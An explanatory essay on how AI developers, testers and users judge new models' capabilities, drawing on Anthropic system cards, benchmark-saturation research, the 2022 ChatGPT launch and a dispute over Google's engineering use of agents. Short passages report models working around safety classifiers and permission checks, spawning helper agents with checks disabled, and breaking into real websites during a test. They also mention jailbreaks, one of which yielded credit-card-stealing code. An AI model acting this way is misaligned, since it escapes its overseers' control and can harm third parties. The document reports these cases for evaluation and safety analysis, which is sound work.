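# How developers and outside users judge a new AI model's capabilities, and what this means for launch decisions

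## Capability judgements and launch decisions

A company that has trained a new AI model holds a release review to decide whether to launch it, for whom, and with what safeguards. Much of the decision depends on the model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well. A language model gains its abilities through training on huge amounts of text and practice problems, not by having developers program them one at a time, so the developer has to find out afterwards what they are. Staff, hired experts, customers and outside researchers all judge what the model can do, and they often disagree.

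One reason is that these people use the model differently. A light user tries it occasionally, on short tasks or with default settings. An intensive user gives it long, demanding work most days and has learned how to set it up. This skill, called elicitation, means drawing out a model's full ability with good prompts, tools, surrounding software and repeated attempts. It can change how two models compare. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Claude Fable 5 files for notes while it played a deck-building computer game. The files improved its play three times more than that of the older Claude Opus 4.8, a difference that someone testing both models without the files would have missed.

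How much weight a person's view deserves depends on their calibration, which is how closely their estimates or stated confidence match later measurements. A well-calibrated engineer who is 80% sure of each of ten claims about a model should be right on about eight.

### From training to sign-off

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a useful example because its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the process at length. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings.

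Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and tests several of them. Early signs suggested that Mythos Preview had very strong general abilities, which worried staff enough to add a new step. Before letting colleagues use an early version widely, they spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) to gain assurance that it would not damage the company's own systems. This is the first point at which people have to use their judgement, well before there is a final model to test. Anthropic seems to have kept this step after Mythos Preview, as its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on a "pre-internal-deployment review process".

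Internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use a model, began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Staff reported what they noticed in their ordinary work. For the first time, Anthropic gave such observations their own section of the system card, "Impressions", reasoning that formal tests often fail to capture a model's character.

The automated tests are the most mechanical part of the assessment. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic ran them on several snapshots of the model and on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide an ability. Staff supplied tools, studied the failures and rewrote the prompts, then reported the highest score any version reached. These steps, known as elicitation, are meant to estimate the most the model can do.

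Expert testing came next. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how good the help is. In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with the model and the organisers measure how much it helped. Both take time, so Anthropic used an earlier snapshot, chosen partly from automated scores and partly from what staff knew about the differences between snapshots. Anthropic relied on the automated scores to argue that this snapshot was comparable to the finished model. Outside groups, including government organisations, also ran their own tests.

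The company's specialists then wrote up the findings, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision under Anthropic's safety policy. That policy defines in advance the levels of ability, called capability thresholds, that trigger stronger safeguards or further review. One threshold concerns a model that could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic revises it often; version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

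Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low, but it released the model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The company noted that its policy had not required this restriction, so the most consequential decision in the review rested on a judgement made outside the thresholds.

Outsiders sometimes check the reasoning too. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed one part of the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. A review on these terms can find holes in an argument but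 can do little to check the evidence behind it.

### Why impressions carry more weight than they did

Automated tests saturate when the best models pass nearly all of them and the scores no longer distinguish between those models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. They count a benchmark as saturated when the top scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest level that seems attainable.

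Their index is based on the gap between the best score and the fifth best. They divide this gap by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce, and call the result R. The index is exp(−R²), so it is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when the gap is large. For a test of 400 questions, the method uses the square root, 20, as the number of questions so that test size does not dominate the result. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93%, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, R is 0.27 and the index is 0.93, or "very high" saturation. With scores of 80% and 60%, the index falls to 0.14, which is "low".

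On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed saturation, and older ones did so more often. Keeping the test questions private, a common precaution, made little difference. The count is less reliable than it looks. The index can be high even when no model has solved the test, because the leading models cluster at a mediocre score. When Akhtar and colleagues changed how strongly the index depends on test size, around four in five benchmarks moved to a different class, although their ranking stayed much the same.

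Frontier models score close to the maximum on some difficult tests. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists a score of 94% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a score of 99.8% for Mythos 5 on the 2026 US mathematics olympiad.

High and low scores give developers different information about whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model fails a fair test after testers have worked to draw out its full ability, it probably cannot do harder tasks of the same kind, but if it passes almost everything, testers learn only that its ability lies somewhere above the level of the test. Anthropic faced this problem in September 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of the model scored within the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card*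 (2026) for the model classed the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic named two substitutes to fill this gap. It described the first, the trend in scores over time, as "highly noisy and backward-looking", and the second, reports from internal users, as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a judgement about automated research for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

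Hired experts also disagree. The red teamers for Mythos 5.1 scored its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights a world-leading expert could offer). Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Three people are too few to show who was badly calibrated, and their scores may differ partly because they worked with the model differently. Anthropic's in-house science fellows said they had to draw on their own expertise to frame questions that got useful answers.

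In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a system card from November, Mowshowitz (2026) describes borderline threshold decisions as "ultimately a function of vibes". The company gathers a lot of data and then somebody decides. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions come out well, but wants to know in advance what score would change the outcome.

The thresholds also need interpretation. In April 2026 the higher of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams create novel weapons. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, many models already did this by making people more productive in general. By September the threshold covered models that could substitute for the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the new wording describes a reasonable main danger,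 but argues that a company should honour a threshold even when it believes a particular crossing shouldn't count, because otherwise its advance commitment means very little. Mowshowitz also grants the counterargument that nobody will write a strict rule if they can never relax it.

### Capability, usefulness, popularity and behaviour

People who disagree about how good a model is are often judging different things. Some mean its capability, which is what it can do, while others mean its usefulness, which depends on the person and the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found Claude Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. A light user who notices no difference between the two models may be right that they are equally useful for their own work, but has little evidence about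 how capable each model is.

The usual measure of usefulness is productivity uplift, which is how much more a person gets done with AI than without it. Uplift can be measured by the speed of the work or by its value, and the two can differ. For example, someone may finish a report in half the time with AI, but the report has little value if nobody needs it.

Popularity is how many people adopt a model and how attached they become to it. Price, speed, manner and habit all affect it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was more capable than all of the company's earlier releases, yet Mowshowitz notes that relatively few people adopted it.

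Behaviour is what a model tends to do, including things nobody asked for. A model's behaviour can improve even as the model becomes more dangerous. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, but warned in the same passage that the model's rare bad actions could be very concerning because it was so capable.

Launch announcements tend to mix evidence of capability, usefulness, behaviour and popularity. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new models helped the company's engineers with software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, and that testers found the models communicated more clearly. The migrations are evidence of capability and usefulness, while clear communication is an aspect of behaviour that probably helps popularity.

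### Why users find what testers miss

Skilled, careful testers can still miss a behaviour because they run far fewer sessions than users do. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use receive billions a day.

Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 sessions. The chance that 10,000 test sessions all pass without this behaviour is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905, so testers have about a 10% chance of seeing it even once. If users then run 10 million sessions, the behaviour can be expected to occur 100 times.

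If testers run 10,000 sessions and never see the behaviour, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than 3 in 10,000. At that rate, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing nothing, and the behaviour would occur 3,000 times among the users. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour in the example at least once, testers would need about 300,000 sessions.

The arithmetic is easy, but the assumptions behind it are hard to satisfy. Each session must have the same small chance of producing the behaviour, independently of the others. The model and its safeguards must stay the same after launch, and testers must recognise the behaviour when it occurs. Most importantly, testers' sessions must resemble users' sessions. Suppose the behaviour arises only in very long coding sessions, which make up one in 1,000 user sessions, and occurs in one in 100 of those. The overall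 rate is still one in 100,000. Testers will never see the behaviour in short chats, however many they run, but they almost certainly will if they run 1,000 long coding sessions.

Developers can also fail to notice what their tests have recorded. According to Mowshowitz, models in one Anthropic test had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 runs, and in three cases (about one in 47,000) they broke into real websites. The test records contained these events, but Anthropic did not notice them until it carried out a large retrospective review.

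Jones and colleagues propose a partial remedy. They put the same query to a model many times to estimate the probability that it produces the bad behaviour, even when most answers are harmless. They then use the ten riskiest queries in the test set to estimate how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be. In trials that tested for dangerous chemical and biological instructions on the now old Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method accounts for the larger number of queries, but it still assumes that test queries and user queries come from the same distribution.

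Heavy internal use also helps by adding real work to the sample. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launching helper agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic reports that such cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

### The two costs of error

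A developer that underestimates a risky model's capabilities may release it with safeguards meant for a weaker one. Anthropic disclosed that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

Overestimating a model's capabilities delays a useful model or reduces trust in warnings. Nine weeks after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Axios pointed out the contrast with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The April judgement may still have been right, because Fable 5 came with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, and Anthropic may have needed the delay to build them. But a reader who remembers only the warning and the release could easily conclude that the danger had been exaggerated, and take the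 next warning less seriously.

Caution also has drawbacks after launch. The filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills. It made a similar choice for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes the wider margin as temporary while the company works to reduce false alarms.

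## ChatGPT in 2022: a launch whose makers expected little

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, its staff were roughly right about what the model could do, but they underestimated how useful ordinary people would find it and how many would want it.

ChatGPT is a chatbot that lets a user exchange typed messages with a language model. When OpenAI launched it in 2022, the San Francisco company had about 300 staff and already sold programmers access to such models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send text to a model and receive its reply. The first version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, an update of the company's 2020 model, GPT-3.

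### A chatbot that OpenAI nearly shelved

According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), the project began in early 2022 as a way to make language models do what users wanted. The team planned to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and expected conversation to supply plenty of feedback. Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager at OpenAI, told Gergely (2023) in *Inside OpenAI* that the product work began that summer, when a few engineers, designers and researchers "grabbed a room" with cofounder Greg Brockman and started trying out ideas.

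Early testers were less enthusiastic about the chatbot than OpenAI had hoped. Brockman told Kahn that people weren't sure what to talk to it about. The company turned to expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. A February 2023 Forbes article, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), adds that the expert versions did not become popular inside OpenAI, and that the company decided in November to release ChatGPT after all, as Stable Diffusion, another firm's image generator, drew attention to AI. Brockman described the decision as almost a "Hail Mary" and told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it."

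Some colleagues remember the testing more favorably. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people behind the chatbot. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman said that testers had used earlier versions for a few months and had positive impressions. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said the private trial had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy it.

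In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test the chatbot. He took the need to pay them as a bad sign, though he granted that anyone close to the details could find some signs of demand. These memories are consistent if the testers liked ChatGPT when they used it but seldom felt a need to use it. A paid trial is also a poor way to find out whether people would use a product on their own.

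### The forecasts and the first week

OpenAI internally called the launch a "low-key research preview". Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced it on Twitter as an early demo with many limitations, though he predicted in the same thread that language interfaces would be "a big deal".

Some employees started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman later announced that it had reached a million users within five days, at least ten times that guess. Kahn reports that Altman had also expected "one order of magnitude less of everything". Teo writes in *ChatGPT just turned one* that the analytics firm Similarweb counted more than 100 million visitors to the site within two months.

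The account of the betting pool comes from an article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in The Atlantic, which Willison (2023) quotes. Tech Policy Press notes that the two journalists interviewed ten current and former employees, but only one described the pool, which was an office bet rather than a company forecast.

OpenAI's preparations are better evidence of what it expected. Brockman told Stratechery that every system that could break did after the launch. The login system became a major bottleneck, and the software that ran the model for the public was fairly inefficient. The research side of the company already had faster code, which staff then rushed to move into the public product. A company that expected a million people in a week would probably have done that before the launch.

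### Who knew about the launch

The Atlantic also reported that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety functions, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. But Jan Leike, then the leader of OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that before the release "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model". "Everybody" is probably not literal, and a person can test a model without hearing when the company plans to release it. Safety staff clearly took part in the preparations, though some did not know about the launch.

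Helen Toner sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and in November 2023 helped to remove Altman, who returned within days. In May 2024, Toner said of the directors, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). Toner repeated this two years later in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and added, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things" (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

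Two more former directors support the central claim. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Tasha McCauley complained that Altman did not tell the board about the decision to launch. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, report that Shivon Zilis testified that all the directors had been extremely worried about "that whole massive thing" going ahead without anyone telling them. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) dates this concern to when the company was preparing the release. Zilis's wording suggests a later date, since nobody would have called the launch massive until the users arrived. A later date also agrees with Toner's account.

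None of the three is neutral. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who defended OpenAI in 2024, did not contest the point in their reply, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. They argued that GPT-3.5 had already been out for eight months, that ChatGPT was only a research project, and that nobody could have foreseen its commercial success.

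Toner's account is therefore very likely true, but people still dispute whether the launch was important enough to take to the board. On this point, Taylor and Summers rely on the same low forecast that proved wrong within a week. If staff had expected millions of users, it would have been hard to argue that the directors did not need to know.

### Ability already on sale

Taylor and Summers were right that the technology was not new. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and its predecessors.

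The difference lay in how the model responded to users. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, released in January 2022, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the better of two answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. ChatGPT's team used much the same method but added examples of conversation, which Fedus said turned out to have a big positive effect. The model became better at guessing what users meant, and users who got a poor answer could rephrase the question.

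A programmer using the API in early 2022 had to work out how to phrase a request so that the model would do something useful. With ChatGPT, a newcomer who had never learned elicitation could get useful results by going back and forth with the model. Kahn writes that in the first 24 hours, a software executive had it debug code, a food blogger got a cookie recipe from it, and many students had it do their homework.

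Curiosity could account for most of the million sign-ups in five days, so that figure is better evidence of popularity than of usefulness. It is harder to explain the 100 million weekly users Altman announced in November 2023 that way. By then, however, OpenAI had added the stronger GPT-4 model and many new features, so the later figure doesn't show how useful the original version was.

It is also hard to say how much of the demand came from the chat format. ChatGPT was free and anyone could sign up, whereas OpenAI had never pitched the earlier models to the public. ChatGPT also arrived after image generators had made people curious about AI. More than three months after the launch, Leike told Heaven that the team did not understand what was driving ChatGPT's spread.

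### The effect of having GPT-4 in hand

Brockman explained in 2026 that staff had been comparing ChatGPT with a better model, GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in about August 2022 but did not release until March 2023. He said that when the company has a new model, staff focus on it and see only flaws in the previous one. They found GPT-3.5 so bad by comparison that they could not imagine anyone wanting it. Brockman called this "my prediction error".

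The timing fits this account. Nolan reports in *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'* that OpenAI gave the chatbot lower priority around the time that Stable Diffusion became popular, after its release in August. That would be just after staff got GPT-4. The account also fits Brockman's post on ChatGPT's first anniversary, in which he wrote that the team had thought the "real moment of excitement" would come with GPT-4. If the account is right, staff correctly expected the public to want a capable AI to talk to, but overestimated how good it had to be first.

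Boredom with the weaker model cannot fully explain the low expectations, because the outside testers were lukewarm too, and most of them had presumably never seen GPT-4. Fedus had doubts because so many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot had failed. About a week before the launch, Meta had taken its Galactica model offline after it produced inaccurate information. In early 2023, Brockman's explanation was that testers did not know what to talk about. He made the comparison with GPT-4 only later, but that proves little, since GPT-4 was still unreleased in early 2023 and he had good reason not to discuss it. Opinions that staff wrote down before August 2022, when they had nothing stronger to compare the chatbot with, would be much better evidence than anyone's memory.

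People can also get used to a model just by using it often, even if they haven't seen a stronger one. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that staff work on these models so much that "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world". Altman similarly told investors in January 2023 that the technology is very impressive in a first demo, but that its weaknesses show after a hundred uses. OpenAI's staff used their own models heavily, which helped them judge what ChatGPT could do and how often it would get things wrong, but made them poor judges of how it would strike someone who had never used a chatbot. Their access to GPT-4, a stronger model, probably made them worse at judging that reaction.

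### Safety work after the launch

The low forecast also affected the release review. Agarwal said that the team did not consider ChatGPT a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use and "we know that it's already safe enough". Staff and outside groups did some extra red teaming, and trusted users gave feedback. GPT-3.5 also produced all the unwanted outputs they found. Schulman said that ChatGPT could be released if it was better than the models already available on factual accuracy and other safety issues. "Limited evaluations" suggested that it was somewhat better, so OpenAI went ahead.

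A standard of this kind compares the models answer by answer but doesn't account for how many answers each will give, or to whom. If ChatGPT produced harmful text half as often as the older models but had ten times as many conversations, it would still produce five times as much harmful text. Agarwal acknowledged something close to this after the launch, saying that ChatGPT's spread had made many problems the team already knew about "bubble up and become critical".

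OpenAI seems to have had few people working on trust and safety when ChatGPT took off. Intelligibberish (2026), a website that summarises Hao's book about the company, puts the team at barely a dozen, too few to monitor millions of users, and reports that new products came out faster than the company could build systems to monitor them. The figure is second-hand and comes from a hostile summary, so it deserves less weight than the interviews, but it is plausible for a company of 300 that expected a small research preview.

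ChatGPT's builders say they spent those weeks working through the worst cases by hand. They collected examples that had spread on Twitter or that users had sent them privately, discussed each one and decided how to fix it. Many were jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing what its developer trained it to refuse, and one produced code for stealing credit card numbers. Staff added successful jailbreaks to the training data. They also used adversarial training, in which one chatbot attacks another and the next version is trained on the attacks that work.

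Morikawa told Gergely that the engineering group behind OpenAI's products grew from about 30 engineers in the summer of 2022 to 130 by November 2023.

### The case for learning through release

OpenAI's defence is that it could not have learned these things any other way. "You can't wait until your system is perfect to release it," Schulman told Heaven. Leike argued that a system's real safety problems are very hard to anticipate before people use it, so developers should watch closely what users do and respond. He added that developers should still fix the problems they can foresee. Fedus went further, claiming that releasing, gathering feedback and refining would produce the most capable and best-aligned technology.

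The ChatGPT launch partly supports this argument. Months of trials with paid testers had not shown how much people wanted the product. Schulman also admitted that he had underestimated how much users would probe the chatbot's politics, and said the team might have collected its training data differently had it known. Jailbreaks are a weaker example because the team knew before the release that they were possible, though users supplied many specific ones that were useful for training.

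The argument depends on two conditions, and OpenAI comfortably met only the first. The first is that mistakes made in public do little harm. That was mostly true of GPT-3.5, whose abilities had been on sale for months, but it would not be true of a model such as Mythos Preview, where a serious cyberattack might be the developer's first sign of a problem. The second is that the developer can see what is going wrong and respond in time, which a dozen people watching millions of users could do only in part. OpenAI had far more staff by the time of its disputed update to GPT-4o in 2025, but it also had far more users.

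OpenAI did not apply the argument to its strongest model. According to Brockman, the company waited about six months between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it, and launched ChatGPT in the meantime partly to test the servers and software that GPT-4 would need.

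## Light and outdated use: Google's engineers and academic evaluators

OpenAI's staff misjudged the demand for ChatGPT partly because they knew language models too well to see one as a newcomer would. Many people have the opposite problem. They have used a model only briefly, or used an old one, but hold firm opinions about what current models can do. They probably underestimate the models more often than not, although light use can also make people overconfident.

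In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, described two groups of people who disagreed about AI because they had used different products. One had tried the free version of ChatGPT some time in the previous year and was laughing at its mistakes. The other paid for the strongest coding agents, models that can run commands and edit files on a computer, and used them professionally in programming, mathematics or research. Karpathy thought both groups were right about what they had seen. He wrote that OpenAI's free voice mode will "fumble the dumbest questions" while the company's best paid coding model can spend an hour restructuring a whole code base, or find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems (quoted in Willison, 2026).

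Karpathy gave two reasons for the unevenness. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests, and nobody has an equally clear check for good writing. Coding is also worth more to business customers, so developers assign more of their staff to it. If he is right, paying for a better model would only partly bring the two groups' views closer, because someone who used it for searches, letters and advice would still not see where it had improved most.

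### How light use misleads

Someone who uses an AI product every day may still be judging an old model. Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many users would guess. When asked in April 2026 how recent its knowledge was, it gave the date April 2024, which places it in the GPT-4o era. People expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the smartest one, and nothing in the conversation shows otherwise.

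Short tasks also hide differences between models. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. On a job with five steps, they succeed about 95% and 99.5% of the time, so a person who tries each a few times will probably notice no difference. On a job with 200 steps, the first succeeds 13% of the time and the second 82%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the job. Real agents often notice and fix their mistakes, but a five-step task gives them little chance to show that ability either.

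People tend to test a model on subjects they already know, because they can judge the answers. An editor who finds a model's prose flat has learned almost nothing about whether it can find a security hole in a web browser. Likewise, a programmer who finds a model brilliant at coding can't assume it also gives sound legal advice.

One bad experience with a model can affect a person's opinion for months. A lawyer who catches a model inventing a court case may sensibly stop using it for legal research. The lawyer then sees no more of its answers, so their opinion doesn't change as developers release better models. Someone who thinks too highly of a model keeps using it and eventually runs into its failures. This is probably the main reason light users underestimate models more often than they overestimate them.

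Finally, light users have had no practice in elicitation. They type one request, read the first answer and stop. When the answer is poor, they cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the ability or the request left out necessary information.

### What people infer from a single answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form a wider opinion of a model from one answer. They asked people recruited through Prolific, an online survey service, how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then showed them a model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers did not name any model. They drew the questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles, and collected 18,972 before-and-after judgements.

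Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. For example, few people would expect an answer about a television sitcom to reveal anything about arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and older language model, to predict which pairs would change someone's estimate, and used its predictions to choose more such pairs. BERT predicted that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing a person's estimate for another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. A correct answer to a basic question about colour hardly changed people's expectations about difficult chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them.

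This method suits people better than language models, because a person who fails an easy question will usually fail a hard one too, while models fail less predictably. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly tracked the positions of players in a puzzle about a soccer team, then failed another with almost the same wording. The greater effect of wrong answers fits the idea that people hold on to early failures, but respondents gave their revised estimates straight away, so the study does not show how long the effect lasts.

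The same habit can make people trust a model too much. Vafa and colleagues compare two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second solve multivariable calculus may trust it with all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the more capable model then produces worse results, with a third of its answers wrong.

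To see whether this happened with real models, the researchers compared BERT's predictions of people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. If *b* is the chance a person gives the model of being right, the person scores *b* when the model is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. The researchers scaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α means a heavier penalty for trusting a wrong answer, and a person should rely on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). With α at 1, the cutoff is 50%, and GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. With α at 99, the cutoff is 99%, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind the much weaker Alpaca at 0.392.

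Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, but the reversal is narrow and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, people would have given those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4's greater ability had not made its failures easier to foresee.

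All eight models are now obsolete, and each respondent saw only one answer before revising an estimate. Real users see many answers and may have learned better habits since 2024. The study is still useful because it distinguishes two errors that light users make: dismissing a model after it gets an easy question wrong, and trusting it after it gets a hard one right.

### The dispute at Google

Professional programmers can be light users too. On 13 April 2026 Steve Yegge, a programmer who had spent about 13 years at Google, posted an account from a friend who had been a technical director there for about 20 years. According to the friend, 20% of Google's engineers used coding agents intensively, 20% refused to use them, and the other 60% still relied on chat tools or simpler coding assistants. Yegge wrote that most of the industry had the same split and compared Google to the tractor maker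 John Deere. He blamed a hiring freeze of more than 18 months, saying that nobody was arriving from other companies to tell Google's engineers how far behind they were.

If this was accurate, most engineers at a leading AI developer had little direct experience of what agents could do on long tasks, and would have been poor judges of their own company's models and its rivals'.

Google's leaders rejected the claim within a day or so, in an exchange that Willison (2026) reproduces. Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud AI, replied that over 40,000 of the company's software engineers used agentic coding every week. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the post "completely false and just pure clickbait". VentureBeat's *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back on claim of uneven AI* adds that Paige Bailey, an engineering lead at DeepMind, said teams there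 had agents "running 24/7".

The two sides contradicted each other less than they seemed to. If only 20% of Google's engineers used agents at all, 40,000 weekly users would mean the company had 200,000 software engineers, which is hard to believe. Osmani's figure is therefore good evidence against the claim that most of them never used agents. But an engineer who asks an agent for one small fix counts the same in a weekly total as one who keeps several agents working all day. The figure shows that many people had access and used it at least occasionally. Judging how heavily they used agents would also require knowing how many engineers Google had, how many hours each spent with agents, and how long and difficult the tasks were.

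Yegge's evidence was weak in other ways. In a talk published by IT Revolution, he credited the comparison with John Deere "100%" to his friend, so the claim was second-hand. The round percentages, which supposedly fit most of the industry, look more like a rule of thumb than a count. A week after the first post, Yegge wrote that employees from several parts of Google had contacted him anonymously and broadly confirmed his claim. They may well have been right about their own teams, but people who agree with a widely shared complaint are more likely to write to its author than people who disagree.

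According to VentureBeat, Yegge offered to withdraw the criticism if Google could show that its engineers used enough tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and had replaced older working habits with agents. Token use measures depth of use better than a weekly count does, but people can inflate it. In the same week, Orosz (2026) reported in *The Pulse* that developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies were deliberately wasting tokens to meet targets for AI use. Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026) reports that Google tied AI use to performance reviews, so its engineers may have had a similar incentive.

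The same pressure can inflate estimates of time saved. A Google employee told 404 Media that staff felt pushed to exaggerate how long a project would have taken without AI (*Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks*, 2026). The employee said it was easy to get AI to generate 100 separate tasks, but finishing the job still needed people and took as long as before.

Later reporting gave Yegge's broader point some support. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026), published on 21 April, drew on unnamed current and former employees and executives to describe growing concern inside Google, particularly at DeepMind, about the company's position in AI coding. An extract on Slashdot adds that some engineers were struggling to adopt AI coding at all. Business Today's *Google engineers turn to Anthropic's Claude Code amid internal challenges*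 (2026) quoted a Google spokesperson's response that the company had seen "tremendous adoption" of its internal tools. These accounts suggest that use was uneven, but they do not confirm Yegge's percentages.

Even frequent use might not have made Google's engineers good judges of agents in general. According to the extract on Slashdot, Google barred most of them from competing coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, citing security, though staff with a business case could request an exception. Osmani had said that staff could use Anthropic's models through Google's own cloud service, but that would not by itself show them what those models could do inside Claude Code. An engineer who has used only one company's agent cannot easily tell whether a failure is a limit of agents in general or a fault in that product.

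The dispute concerned staff tools, and any effect on a launch is hard to trace. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August, when Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job to become chairman, that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule. But a delay can have many causes, and this one does not show how engineers were using agents in April. The clearer risk is to Google's own oversight, because managers who assumed that all 40,000 weekly users were experienced would overestimate how much their staff could tell them about a new model's abilities.

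### Academic studies of older models

Academic evaluators usually test a model much more systematically than a casual user does, but by the time they publish, other people may be using something far better. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure that gap in *Frontier Lag*, an audit they first posted in May and revised in September.

For its September version, the audit searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303. A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek screened the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. For each paper, the audit measures the gap between the most capable model tested and the best one publicly available at the time of the test. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index,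 which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

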